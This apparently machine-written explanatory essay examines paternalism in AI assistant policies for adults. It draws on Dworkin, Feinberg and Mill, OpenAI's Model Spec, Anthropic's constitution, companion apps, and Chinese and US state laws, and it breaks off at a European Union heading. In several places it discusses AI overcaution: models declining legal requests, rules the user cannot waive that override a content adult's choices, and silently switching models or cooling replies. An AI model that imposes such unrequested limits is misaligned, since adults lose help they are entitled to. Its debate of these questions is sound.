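# Paternalism and autonomy in AI assistant safety policy for adult users

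## What makes a limit on an adult's use of AI paternalistic?

Paternalism is interference with a person's choice, without their consent, for their own good. Motorcycle helmet laws are a standard example. The issue now arises with AI because many adults talk to chatbots for comfort, friendship or romance, or while they grieve, and companies and governments have begun to limit how chatbots respond. The same limit may protect someone in danger and take away something that a competent adult has chosen and values.

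Emotional and relational use means using an AI system for comfort, companionship, friendship, romance or the simulation of a person, rather than to get a task done. Some people use companion apps, such as Replika or Character.AI, which are designed for an ongoing relationship with an AI character. People also confide in general-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT or Claude. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues argue in *The Code That Binds Us* that a user can form a relationship with any conversational assistant, even one made for teaching or office work.

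In February 2026, 10% of US adults said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, gives a much higher figure of 27% of adult internet users, but this includes people who had chatted only to amuse themselves. Pew's numbers are the better guide to how many adults use chatbots for comfort and company. Among the adults Elon counted, 83% had used ChatGPT for some purpose in the past six months and only 8% had used Character.AI.

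An invented case makes the definitions easier to test. A healthy widower of 60 lives alone and talks to a general-purpose assistant for an hour or two every evening about his day and his late wife. He knows that it is software, and he calls it a friend. Few people his age turn to chatbots for emotional support (4% of those aged 50 to 64, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). Calling a chatbot a friend is less unusual, since 31% of the Elon group consider theirs one. The company then changes the product so that after thirty minutes of personal conversation the assistant stops, suggests that he ring somebody, and will not return to personal subjects until the next day.

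### Three conditions

Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets three conditions for a paternalistic act: it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, that person has not consented to it, and it is done only because it is believed to serve that person's welfare, interests or values. Autonomy here means a person's capacity and right to run their life by their own values. Both sides of the dispute over AI companionship appeal to autonomy. The cut-off takes a decision away from the widower, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* records a concern that AI companions may reduce autonomy, for instance by encouraging addictive behaviour.

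Dworkin calls interference the hardest condition to define. He gives the case of a father who distrusts one child's handling of money and leaves that child's share to a sibling to manage. The child had no legal claim to the inheritance, so it is hard to say that the father interfered with anything. A company could likewise argue that no customer has a claim to a chatbot's friendship. The cut-off would clearly be interference if a legislature had ordered it under threat of penalties, but this is less obvious when a company acts alone. Dworkin advises choosing the analysis that is most useful for the problem at hand, and by that standard the cut-off should count as interference. It closes an option that the widower was using, and if the other large companies adopt the same rule, he will have no comparable alternative. The argument would be weaker against a company that had never offered personal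 conversation.

The consent condition is simpler. It requires only that he has not agreed, even if he has never objected. If the company quietly retrained the assistant to answer him more coolly, he might notice only that the talks had gone flat, but he would not have consented. Manzini and colleagues follow a standard account from medical ethics, on which consent is valid only if the person has the capacity to give it, gives it without coercion and knows the relevant facts. The company can point to the terms of service he accepted, but he learns very little from a clause that reserves a right to change the service. He would have consented if he had set the thirty-minute limit himself. Some people do want a check on their own habits, and 20% of the Elon group had used AI to assess whether their use of AI was healthy or dependent.

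Whether the company imposes the cut-off for the bereaved man's own good depends on its reasons. If it does so only because its staff believe that long evenings with a chatbot keep him from his friends, all three conditions for paternalism hold. If it does so to save computing costs, the cut-off is not paternalistic, even though he loses the same conversation.

The question of paternalism applies to single replies as well as to rules. In *Adaptive Capitulation*, Lee (2026) ran scripted conversations 900 times on three commercial models. In one script, a distressed 30-year-old user asks which luxury item would make them look impressive. Claude 4.6 went along with the purchase in none of its 100 runs and addressed the distress instead, while GPT 5.4 went along in 74 and Grok 4.1 in 98. Lee tested the models without the instructions that consumer apps normally add, so app users may see different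 results. Buying a luxury item is legal and the user asked plainly, but whether withholding the answer was paternalistic depends on why the developer trained the model to respond that way, which cannot be determined from transcripts.

### Soft and hard, means and ends

Soft paternalism permits intervention only when a choice is not sufficiently voluntary, for example because someone has deceived or manipulated the person, or because the person is in a crisis. The classic example is John Stuart Mill's traveller, who is about to cross a damaged bridge. A bystander who cannot make him understand the danger may hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about it. If he does and still wants to cross, the soft paternalist lets him go. A hard paternalist may keep holding him, because hard paternalism overrides even an informed and voluntary choice for the chooser's own good.

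The philosopher Joel Feinberg, who opposed hard paternalism, asked whether a choice is "voluntary enough", and he set a higher standard when the harm at stake was larger or harder to reverse. According to Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, a choice is less voluntary on this view if it is made under duress, in haste, in an emotional state unsuited to clear thinking, or because of faulty reasoning or a mistake about a relevant fact. Correcting the widower would be soft paternalism at most if he believed that a human employee was typing the replies. So would steps to keep him safe on a night when he was suicidal. As first described, though, he knows what he is talking to and has gone on choosing it for months, so stopping him is hard paternalism. The company cannot make the cut-off soft paternalism by predicting that he will be grateful in a year because, as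 Arneson notes, Feinberg held that voluntariness concerns the quality of the choice now, and later approval does not change it.

Paternalism can also be classified by what it corrects. Dworkin calls it weak when it interferes only with means that are likely to defeat a person's own ends, and strong when it replaces the ends. Someone who prefers safety to convenience but leaves the seatbelt off has chosen poor means. A motorcyclist who prefers the wind in his hair to greater safety has a different end, and a helmet law overrides it. Suppose the widower says that he wants to make new friends and that the assistant is helping him to practise, but he has in fact stopped going out. Pressing him on this corrects his means. If he says that he has had his share of company and likes his evenings as they are, a limit designed to get him out of the house replaces his idea of a good life with somebody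 else's. Companies will often find it hard to tell which case they are dealing with.

### Nudges and the other measures

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use the word "nudge" for a change in how choices are presented that predictably alters behaviour without forbidding anything or significantly changing economic incentives. Examples include putting fruit at eye level in a canteen and enrolling staff in a pension plan but letting them opt out. Thaler and Sunstein call their programme libertarian paternalism because it leaves every choice open and aims at the chooser's good as the chooser sees it. Much of it does not meet Dworkin's conditions for paternalism. A warning label on a cigarette packet, for example, does not interfere with any smoker's liberty.

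Hidden nudges are more troubling. A company could make the assistant's replies shorter and duller after half an hour, so that the widower goes to bed without knowing why. This removes none of his options, but he would probably reject the influence if he knew about it, which Dworkin treats as a plausible sign that a nudge limits autonomy. A nudge may not need to be secret to work. Dworkin cites a study of end-of-life care in which a default kept its effect after people learned that it had been chosen to influence them, although that is one study in a very different setting.

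The measures open to a company or a legislature are wider than nudges. For the widower they would look like this:

- Information: a notice states that the assistant is software and describes what researchers know about heavy use.
- Reminders: a message appears after an hour and gives the time he has spent.
- Changed defaults: the memory of earlier conversations starts switched off, and he can switch it on.
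- Redirection to people: the assistant suggests his sister or a bereavement group, or a helpline if he is in crisis.
- Time limits: the conversation ends after a fixed period.
- Refusal: the assistant declines some requests, such as speaking in the character of his wife.
- Removal of a feature: the company withdraws the voice or the personality that he has grown used to.

Public health ethicists rank interventions by how much they interfere with choice. Information and reminders leave a user free to continue. So does a changed default, if the user can find the setting to change it back. Redirection leaves the user free only if the assistant also responds to what they said. Time limits, refusals and the removal of features take options away, and removal can hurt people who were doing well. Manzini and colleagues report that when the company behind Replika discontinued some features, users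 felt that they had lost a best friend, or that their partner had "got a lobotomy".

The best-known statement of where pressure on an adult must stop is the harm principle in Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill holds that society may use power over a member of a civilised community against his will only to prevent harm to others. The person's own good, physical or moral, is not a sufficient reason. Mill writes, "Over himself, over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign." He applies the principle to the pressure of public opinion as well as to legal penalties, but only for people "in the maturity of their faculties", which excludes children. Others may still reason or plead with a person about his choices, so long as they do not compel him or punish him for ignoring them.

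### Other reasons for the same rule

The widower could face the same cut-off for reasons other than concern for him, such as protecting other people. If he neglected a disabled brother in his care to talk to the chatbot, or spent his evenings planning an attack on a neighbour, the harm principle itself would allow someone to step in.

A rule might also restrain the company selling the assistant. Suppose the assistant begged a user to stay whenever he said goodnight, because longer sessions sell subscriptions. A ban on such pleading would stop manipulation without taking away anything he chose. Dworkin's *Paternalism* (1972) likewise does not count truth-in-advertising laws as paternalistic, since they give consumers information that they would want anyway. But a rule addressed to companies can still be paternalistic. Dworkin's example is a ban on making cigarettes, which restricts manufacturers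 in order to protect smokers, who could avoid the harm by not smoking. He calls this "impure" paternalism. A law that forbade companies to offer friendly conversation to informed adults would be paternalistic in the same way.

A third motive is fear of lawsuits. A company that ends emotional conversations to avoid being sued is protecting itself, so the limit isn't paternalistic, though the widower may find it harder to forgive than misplaced kindness.

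Some people simply disapprove of personal relationships with AI. One respondent in the Elon survey wrote that the idea of AI "being anything personal is abhorrent to me". Philosophers use the term legal moralism for turning such a feeling into a rule for everyone. Feinberg's *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle* distinguishes a moderate version, which still appeals to harm because it holds that a society needs a shared moral code to survive, from a pure version, which would suppress immoral conduct for its own sake. Moralism is easy to confuse with concern for the widower's character. Someone who thinks that befriending a machine will coarsen him wants to protect him, but a moralist would object even if it did him no damage.

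In practice, these reasons are mixed. Dworkin noted that legislators may have passed motorcycle helmet laws for the riders' own sake, but the Rhode Island Supreme Court upheld one because injured riders might end up supported at public expense. Although he found that reasoning dubious, it exposes a problem with his later definition, which counts an act as paternalistic only if the person's good is the sole reason for it. A lawyer can nearly always supply another reason, and the act then no longer counts as paternalistic.

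In *The Normative Core of Paternalism*, Grill argues that asking for the main reason does not help. A secondary concern for the person's good may still decide whether the action is taken, and a rule whose main reason is paternalistic may have other reasons that would be enough to justify it. Grill therefore proposes applying the word "paternalistic" to an action paired with one reason for it, rather than to the action itself. The cut-off is paternalistic when paired with the widower's welfare but not when paired with the fear of lawsuits, and each pair needs its own defence.

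This gives a workable test, which is whether other reasons still justify the rule when the widower's own good is left out. His evenings with the AI harm nobody else. Manipulation by the seller would justify only a ban on pleading, which is a much narrower rule. The risk of lawsuits might explain a cut-off for everyone, if the company cannot tell him from a user in crisis, but legal exposure is a weak reason to end an adult's conversation. A better reason is that the cut-off protects users in crisis, whose choices may not be voluntary enough. For them the intervention is soft. The widower gives up his evenings for their benefit, and whether that is fair depends on how many of them there are, how much the cut-off helps them, and whether a milder measure would do.

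## What do AI companies restrict for adults, and how do their rules work?

The widower's thirty-minute cut-off was a made-up example. Most of the limits that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, places on adults are rules about how the model should reply, which it publishes in its Model Spec. Anyone can look up how the model should answer a lonely user, and whether that user can tell it to answer differently. The spec describes OpenAI's aims, and the company concedes that its models do not fully meet them. The rules on companionship date from the version of 27 October 2025, and OpenAI rewrote much of the document a year later.

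### How the Model Spec ranks instructions

ChatGPT gets instructions from several directions at once. OpenAI trains general rules into the model and can add messages that the user never sees. A business that builds an app on the model adds instructions of its own, and then the user types a request. To settle conflicts between them, OpenAI (2025) gives every instruction one of five levels of authority. From highest to lowest, they are:

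- Root: rules that nobody can override during a conversation. OpenAI can change them only by rewriting the Model Spec or the detailed policies behind it.
- System: rules that OpenAI can vary between products or groups of users, for instance by age. Developers and users cannot override them.
- Developer: instructions from the business that built the app, together with defaults that this business can change.
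- User: the user's own instructions, together with defaults that the user can change by asking explicitly.
- Guideline: defaults that give way to context. A user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has in effect already allowed it to swear.

The model should first gather every instruction that might apply and note its level. It should then drop any that conflict with the wording or purpose of a higher-level instruction, or that a later message at the same level has replaced, and follow the rest.

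If the widower asks the assistant to stop suggesting a bereavement counsellor, his request overrides the default of gently encouraging people to seek further support, where appropriate, because that default has user-level authority. If he were using an app whose developer had told the model to recommend counselling, the developer's instruction would override his request. He also couldn't get a firm diagnosis of his insomnia by asking for one, because under a developer-level default the model gives medical information rather than definitive advice. Only the developer can lift that default, and in ChatGPT the developer may be OpenAI itself.

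An adult therefore controls the two lowest levels. OpenAI prefers to put as many instructions as it can at the lowest level, to empower users and "avoid being paternalistic". This is a sensible use of defaults. A guideline is easier to opt out of than most nudges, since the user doesn't have to find a setting.

Nobody can override root rules in any conversation. OpenAI introduced the name in September 2025. Until then, the top level was called Platform and had the same authority as System. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI separated the two to make clear which rules nobody can override. It reserves root for rules it considers necessary across the whole range of people who use its models. Most of these rules prohibit behaviour that could contribute to a catastrophe, cause direct physical harm, break the law or undermine the ranking itself.

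### The rule on real-world ties

In October 2025 OpenAI added a root-level section called "Respect real-world ties", which it says is meant to discourage language or behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. The model should support the user's connection to the wider world, even if the user sees the model as a companion. It may not engage anyone in a relationship "that undermines the user's capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions", and it may not escalate emotional closeness on its own initiative, for example by starting to flirt.

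OpenAI gives most of the detail in sample conversations, with replies marked as compliant or as violations. In one, a user admits to developing romantic feelings for the assistant and asks whether that is okay. In the compliant reply, the assistant warmly says that it is, as long as the feelings don't damage real-life relationships or lead the user to withdraw from what matters. In the violation, the assistant says it feels the same way and claims to see the user as nobody else could. When another user feels lonely tonight, the assistant may offer to talk, but it may not say it wishes it could be there to hold them.

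The other two examples concern advice. When a user thinks about dropping all their friends, the model should acknowledge the frustration and suggest that the user share their feelings with those friends, without inviting the user to rely on the model instead. When a user asks whether to break up with a boyfriend, the model should help them think it through and leave the decision to them.

Much of this restricts the company rather than the user. Like a ban on begging users to stay, it mostly prevents manipulation, and the widower would notice little difference. He could still call the assistant a friend, talk to it every evening and get a kind answer. The ban on escalation covers only what the model starts, so it does not obviously stop an adult from asking for affection.

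The word "desire" is harder to defend. Suppose the widower is content with his evenings and wants the assistant to stop mentioning other people. He can switch off the user-level advice about seeking support, but he cannot waive the root-level rule that the model should support his connection to the wider world. If the model keeps urging him to see people, it is correcting his goals rather than how he pursues them. None of the sample conversations involves someone who is content and has decided to see less of others, so they don't show how the model should treat him. The model would also have to tell from text alone whether the chatbot had weakened his desire for company or he had turned to it because he had already lost that desire.

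Another part of the Model Spec is in tension with this preference for human company. OpenAI tells the model never to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, and to support their thinking without trying to influence their conclusions. One can reconcile the two by treating the preference as OpenAI's agenda rather than the model's, but a user would hardly notice the difference.

It is also unclear why the rule needs root authority. Becoming less close to one's neighbours is not catastrophic, physically harmful or illegal. One reasonable argument for preventing users from changing the rule is that a person whom a chatbot has already isolated is unlikely to switch the protection back on. There is also a good argument for binding developers, who could otherwise use OpenAI's model to build a chatbot that acts like a jealous girlfriend. But a system-level rule would bind both users and developers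 and, unlike a root-level rule, would let OpenAI relax it for adults who understand what they are asking for.

### The 2026 rewrite

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*): faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Facilitating agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI also retired most of its detailed style rules so that the model adapts to each person's preferences.

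In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the old and new texts and finds the ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged. He quotes a new passage on paternalism, in which OpenAI warns that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". The model may raise something the user has overlooked, such as that they might regret sending an angry email, but it may not treat its prediction of what they would decide on reflection as a decision they have made. This is close to Feinberg's view of later approval, and it would count against the widower's cut-off.

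The passage is in some tension with a rule about human company that users cannot waive. Newsroom America lists the main changes and includes none to the section on real-world ties, which is weak evidence that the section is still at root level. If it is, the model must apply OpenAI's judgment about all users even though it is also told not to substitute its own judgment for the user's.

### Distress, testing and routing

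The October 2025 update also extended the rules on self-harm to cover signs of delusion and mania. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who feels incredible after two nights without sleep senses universal truths coming closer and wants the cheapest flight to Iceland tomorrow. The compliant reply suggests rest and a talk with a professional or a loved one, and it lists no flights. The case for interfering depends on signs that the choice is not voluntary enough, and those signs are fairly strong here. Mill's traveller could cross the bridge by showing that he knew the danger, but OpenAI's example doesn't show what the user could say to get the flights.

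In conversations about mental health more generally, the model should listen without judgment, avoid diagnosing, offer crisis resources when appropriate, and never change the subject or end the conversation. This default would rule out the widower's cut-off on any evening when he was talking about his grief.

OpenAI's post on sensitive conversations, published with the update, defines emotional reliance as showing signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real-world relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Affection or a nightly habit alone does not meet this definition, so the widower would fall outside it as long as those parts of his life were not suffering. To train for this standard, OpenAI described the replies it did and did not want, asked mental health experts to review them, and trained the model towards the better ones. On more than 1,000 deliberately difficult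 conversations, an automated grader judged 97% of the updated GPT-5 model's replies compliant, compared with 50% for the previous version. This shows that OpenAI can train a model to follow its standard, but the test did not measure whether compliant replies improve users' relationships with other people.

A broader test covers the whole Model Spec. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, gave OpenAI's models 596 short prompts that covered 225 requirements. GPT-5 Thinking scored each reply from 1 to 7 five times, and only a median of 6 or 7 counted as compliance. GPT-4o complied on 72% of the prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. GPT-5 Thinking therefore graded its own replies and scored highest, although researchers reviewed every prompt and checked the grading criteria against human labels. With fewer than three prompts per requirement on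 average, the test can establish little about any single rule. Guo and Wolfe used simple everyday scenarios, and they list longer conversations as something still to be added. Longer conversations are probably more important for testing a rule about relationships that develop over months than for testing most other rules.

OpenAI has also changed which model answers users in acute distress. By early October 2025, ChatGPT was sending the parts of conversations that showed such distress to slower models that reason before they reply. On 3 October, OpenAI announced that GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, now handled these parts just as well. It said ChatGPT would send them to GPT-5 Instant instead when the user had selected a model without reasoning, such as GPT-4o, which many people had chosen for companionship and which OpenAI retired from ChatGPT in February 2026. ChatGPT would tell users which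 model was active if they asked.

Switching models for someone in a crisis is soft paternalism and easy to defend. It is harder to defend when a classifier flags the message of a bereaved person who is sad but perfectly competent. They chose one model and got another, and unless they think to ask, they may notice only a change of tone. OpenAI's announcement describes no setting for declining the switch. The Model Spec partly guards against hidden influence by forbidding the model to quietly apply higher-level instructions in a way that misleads the user. But OpenAI exempts instructions marked confidential, and a reply can be cooler than before without being misleading.

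### "Treat our adult users like adults"

OpenAI was promising adults more freedom while it tightened its rules on attachment. It had written in the May 2024 Model Spec that it was exploring whether it could responsibly allow sexual content in age-appropriate settings. In September 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said staff used the phrase "treat our adult users like adults" to mean extending freedom as far as possible without causing harm or undermining anyone else's freedom. As an example, he said the model should not flirt much by default but should do so if an adult asks. This is compatible with the rule on real-world ties, which bars only flirtation that the model starts.

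In October 2025 Altman went further and promised erotica for verified adults. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed the feature, known as adult mode, twice and then, according to the Financial Times, shelved it indefinitely in March 2026 after objections from staff, advisers and investors. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted to research the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. In September 2026 adult mode still had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests, according to the Brazilian newspaper column Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

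Whether the retreat was paternalistic depends on the objection in question. An investor who worries about the company's reputation is not acting for the user's good, and someone who fears that minors will get past the age check wants to protect other people. The wish to study emotional attachment first does concern the user's own good, because it is about what verified adults might do to themselves. It is a respectable reason for a pause, but a pause with no end date restricts adults as much as a ban. OpenAI can reply that it took nothing away, since ChatGPT had never openly offered erotica.

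OpenAI wants the model to refuse without moralizing. In another sample conversation, a user asks whether it is all right to enjoy hardcore erotica with his wife. The model should say yes, and OpenAI marks a reply as a violation if it urges him to consider his values and personal growth. When he then asks why the model won't help him write some, it should tell him that company policy prohibits explicit material and offer to critique his story or work on the characters. It should not invent a moral justification for the policy or let him persuade it to write the erotica anyway.

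OpenAI applies the same general principles to adults and teenagers, but for users under 18 it puts safety first even when safety conflicts with other goals. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* describes a separate version, launched in August 2026, for anyone the system estimates to be under 18. For adults, no single goal always comes first, so the authority level of each rule matters a lot.

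### Anthropic's constitution

*Claude's Constitution* sets out the values and character that Anthropic wants its general-access Claude models to have, and is the final authority for the company's other guidance and training. Mowshowitz contrasts this emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action, and thinks the 2026 rewrite has widened the gap.

In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to weigh a person's welfare against their autonomy, and generally to favour autonomy when a legal activity endangers only the person who chose it. Anthropic judges reliance on Claude by whether the person would endorse it on reflection. Claude may give emotional support to someone who depends on it, while showing that it cares about them having other sources of support. Users can ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they talk about personal struggles, if there are no signs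 of risk.

The reflection test suits the widower better than OpenAI's rule does. If he has thought about his evenings and is content with them, Claude has little reason to object, whereas under OpenAI's wording the loss of his desire for company is a problem in itself. But the test's results are harder to predict. A ChatGPT user can look up the level of a rule and know whether asking will change it, while a Claude user depends on how the model weighs one value against another. Claude may be more protective than the text suggests. Its replies to the distressed shopper in Lee's script are hard to describe as favouring autonomy, even if the distress justified some hesitation. Anthropic accepts that training is imperfect and promises to report in its system cards, the technical documents that accompany new models, where Claude's behaviour departs from what the company intended.

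### Companion apps and self-imposed limits

Adults who want romance from a chatbot can find it at other companies. In July 2025 Elon Musk's xAI added animated companions to its Grok app. One of them, Ani, played a flirtatious girlfriend, and users who kept talking to her could unlock more revealing outfits. OpenAI's rule would prohibit the flirting whenever the model started it. The outfit rewards raise a separate worry about manipulation, because they give users a reason to continue that is unrelated to the conversation.

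Replika lets users choose what kind of relationship to have, including a romantic one if they pay. But a permissive company can still treat its customers paternalistically, or simply badly, when it changes its rules. In February 2023 Replika's maker, Luka, removed erotic role-play without asking the people who used it. A month later it restored the feature for users who had joined before the change.

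Adults might also want to set their own limits, which would raise no problem of consent. OpenAI says ChatGPT users can set the assistant's base style and adjust its warmth and use of emoji, so someone who felt too attached could make it colder. A stricter limit is hard to set by instruction, because the ranking that lets users override OpenAI's defaults also lets a later message replace an earlier one at the same level. If the widower tells the assistant on Sunday to refuse personal conversation after eleven, he can cancel that instruction at midnight on Monday.

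A protection that works outside the conversation avoids this problem. One example is a trusted contact, someone the user names in advance and the company may alert in an emergency. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it was considering an opt-in feature like this for severe cases. Because the adult would choose the contact and the arrangement while well, an alert would follow their own earlier decision.

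The table compares what an adult can change in each product under the rules described above.

| Product | What an adult can change or switch off | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Tone, warmth and emoji; the neutral stance on disputed questions; suggestions to seek support in conversations about mental health | The rule on real-world ties, as written in October 2025; the restriction on erotica; the routing of conversations that show distress |
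| Claude | Suggestions of professional help, if there are no signs of risk; gentle feedback; clean language | Safety information when a life is at risk; Claude's trained concern about harmful reliance |
| Grok companions | The choice of character, including a flirtatious one | xAI's ban on sexual content involving minors |
| Replika | The kind of relationship, with romance for paying users | Luka's decisions to add or remove features |

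## What does the law require when the user is an adult?

A legal duty is harder for a company to drop than its own policy. OpenAI can rewrite its Model Spec whenever it chooses, and Luka removed a feature from Replika without asking its customers. Some legal duties require a company to inform the user, for example with a notice that the companion is software, or to interrupt a conversation that the user may then resume. Others limit what the company may offer or ban a practice altogether. For an adult, it also matters whether a ban restrains only the seller or takes away something the user wants.

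### China's rules on human-like AI

Chinese law regulates adult use more extensively than American or European law does. On 10 April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies published interim measures on "anthropomorphic" AI services, which imitate a person. The measures took effect on 15 July. *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), by the Tokyo law firm シティユーワ法律事務所, translates the full text into Japanese, and Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises it in English.

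The measures cover services that simulate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication, and that offer the public in China sustained emotional interaction. The word "sustained" narrows the scope of the earlier draft, which covered emotional interaction in general, according to Singer and Sheehan (2026) in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*. Customer service bots, work assistants and teaching tools are exempt only if they involve no sustained emotional interaction, so a company can't avoid the rules just by calling its product a work assistant. The widower's general-purpose assistant might well be covered if he lived in China and it had enough of a personality. Latham & Watkins thinks the measures are unlikely to apply to providers based abroad.

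Several duties only require the company to inform users. It must make clear to every user that they are dealing with AI. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence or addiction, it must also display a prominent alert, such as a pop-up, stating that AI generated the content. The measures do not define excessive dependence. A company has to watch how people use the service, and perhaps what they write, to find the users who need the alert. Many of those users, like the widower, already know that they are dealing with AI.

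Whenever continuous use exceeds two hours, the company must also remind the user to keep an eye on the time, either in the chat or in a pop-up. Latham & Watkins say this reminder is for users who show signs of dependence, but the full text applies it to all continuous use over two hours, and *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (杨, 2026) describes it the same way. On most evenings the widower would not see the reminder. If he did, he could keep talking, because the measures set no time limit for adults.

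The crisis duty is much more intrusive. Companies must require users to register and provide their age and details such as a guardian or emergency contact. When a user's mood swings to an extreme, the service must produce calming replies and encourage them to seek help. If a user clearly shows an intention to attempt suicide or self-harm, or is suffering a serious financial loss, the company must step in to help and promptly notify the guardian or emergency contact.

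OpenAI considered a similar arrangement that users would choose for themselves. An adult in China may pick the contact but cannot decline the arrangement. When a life is at risk, this is soft paternalism. The case for intervening is weaker when only money is at risk, because a competent adult can lose a large sum on an investment he understood and may not want the company to tell a relative. The measures make the whole duty subject to privacy protection but don't explain how to reconcile the two. The December 2025 draft would also have required a human to take over in a crisis, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, but the final text leaves this out.

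Other provisions give users more freedom. When someone asks to leave, by closing a window, speaking or typing a keyword, the service must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation to keep them. Like a ban on pleading, this rule restricts only the company. A company that closes a service must give advance notice if it can, and it must let users copy or delete their chat histories. Both duties would have some value to someone about to lose a companion.

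The broadest bans concern attachment. A company may not make it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction. It also may not pander to users excessively, induce emotional dependence and damage their real relationships. Translators disagree about whether these last three elements make up one offence or several. In the Japanese version, a company breaks the rule by pandering in a way that creates dependence and harms relationships. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) puts "or" between the elements, which would make each one an offence. On the first reading, the company breaks no rule by giving the widower contented evenings. On the second, a regulator could object to his dependence even if his friendships had not suffered.

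The measures also forbid pornography and content that goes against "socialist core values", for adults as well as children. An adult mode like the one OpenAI promised would be illegal under them. The reason for these bans has little to do with the user's welfare, so they are better described as legal moralism than as paternalism.

Companies must also guide older adults towards healthy use, display risk warnings prominently and respond quickly to their requests for help. Chinese law generally counts people as elderly from 60, so the widower would qualify. The draft would have forbidden companies to simulate an elderly user's relatives, as Geopolitechs reports. The final measures forbid virtual relatives and partners only for minors, and they encourage companionship services for the elderly. The law therefore does not rule out an assistant that speaks as his late wife, although 杨 reports that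 major Chinese platforms have suspended such characters.

Regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and suspend new registrations. If a company refuses to comply or the case is serious, they can stop the service and add a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000), or up to 200,000 yuan if someone's life or health was harmed. These fines apply where no other law sets a penalty. A large company can easily afford them and will worry far more about suspension.

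### The American states

Twelve US states have passed companion chatbot laws, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. When the user is an adult, the laws mostly require providers to give the user information.

New York's law does not distinguish between adults and minors. Under the text in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025), a company must tell users at the beginning of an interaction that they are not communicating with a human, though it need not do so more than once a day. It must repeat the notice at least every three hours if the interaction continues. The governor's office described this under the heading "Interrupt extended use", according to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions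 operating in New York State*. The heading oversells the requirement, because the notice does not have to mention the time or a break and so interrupts use no more than any other message would.

The law also requires companies that offer an AI companion to have a protocol that makes reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refers the user to a crisis service. The user may ignore the referral. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and the penalties, up to $15,000 a day, go to a suicide prevention fund.

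California's SB 243 requires less disclosure to adults than New York's law does. Under the bill's text (LegiScan, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025), a company must disclose that the chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. It must also prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service, and publish its protocol. The referral gives users information, but the content rule restricts what the chatbot may say. The reminder every three hours, which does suggest a break, goes only to users the company knows are minors. Unlike in New York, anyone who suffers an injury from a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and either actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

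An earlier version would have protected adults more. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, it would have required companies to give every user a notice at the start and every three hours, and to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging heavier use. The final law has no rule on rewards. Respect for adult choice does not explain why, since an adult who likes the conversation loses nothing without unpredictable rewards.

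The other states' laws are similar. Tobey and colleagues find that all twelve laws require disclosure and crisis protocols for users generally. Some states require the disclosure only at the outset, while others require it repeatedly. Washington also forbids chatbots to tell any user that they are human. Several states extend the crisis protocols to severe emotional crises, eating disorders or violence towards others, and Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require further steps when the signs are repeated or severe. But the duties to curb engagement rewards, emotional manipulation and dependence generally apply only when the user is a minor, as do those on sexual content.

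Whether these laws cover the widower's assistant depends on small differences in wording. New York exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance, and its definition covers only systems that remember the user, ask unprompted questions about emotions and sustain a personal dialogue. California exempts bots used *only* for purposes such as customer service or productivity, which doesn't describe ChatGPT well. Even so, Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns of continuing uncertainty over general-purpose products.

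California may go further with Assembly Bill 1988, which would require a "crisis interruption pause" and a referral to the 988 crisis line after two credible expressions of crisis within 72 hours, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). The board recommended supporting the bill. CalMatters' *AB 1988* (2026) shows that it had reached the state Senate by 21 May 2026. Unlike a notice, a mandatory pause stops the conversation whether or not the person wants to continue. The California law closest to the widower's cut-off applies only to minors. Signed on 10 September 2026, it limits how long they can use chatbots, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). New York's bill S9051B, on unsafe companion features, also covers only minors.

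### The European Union

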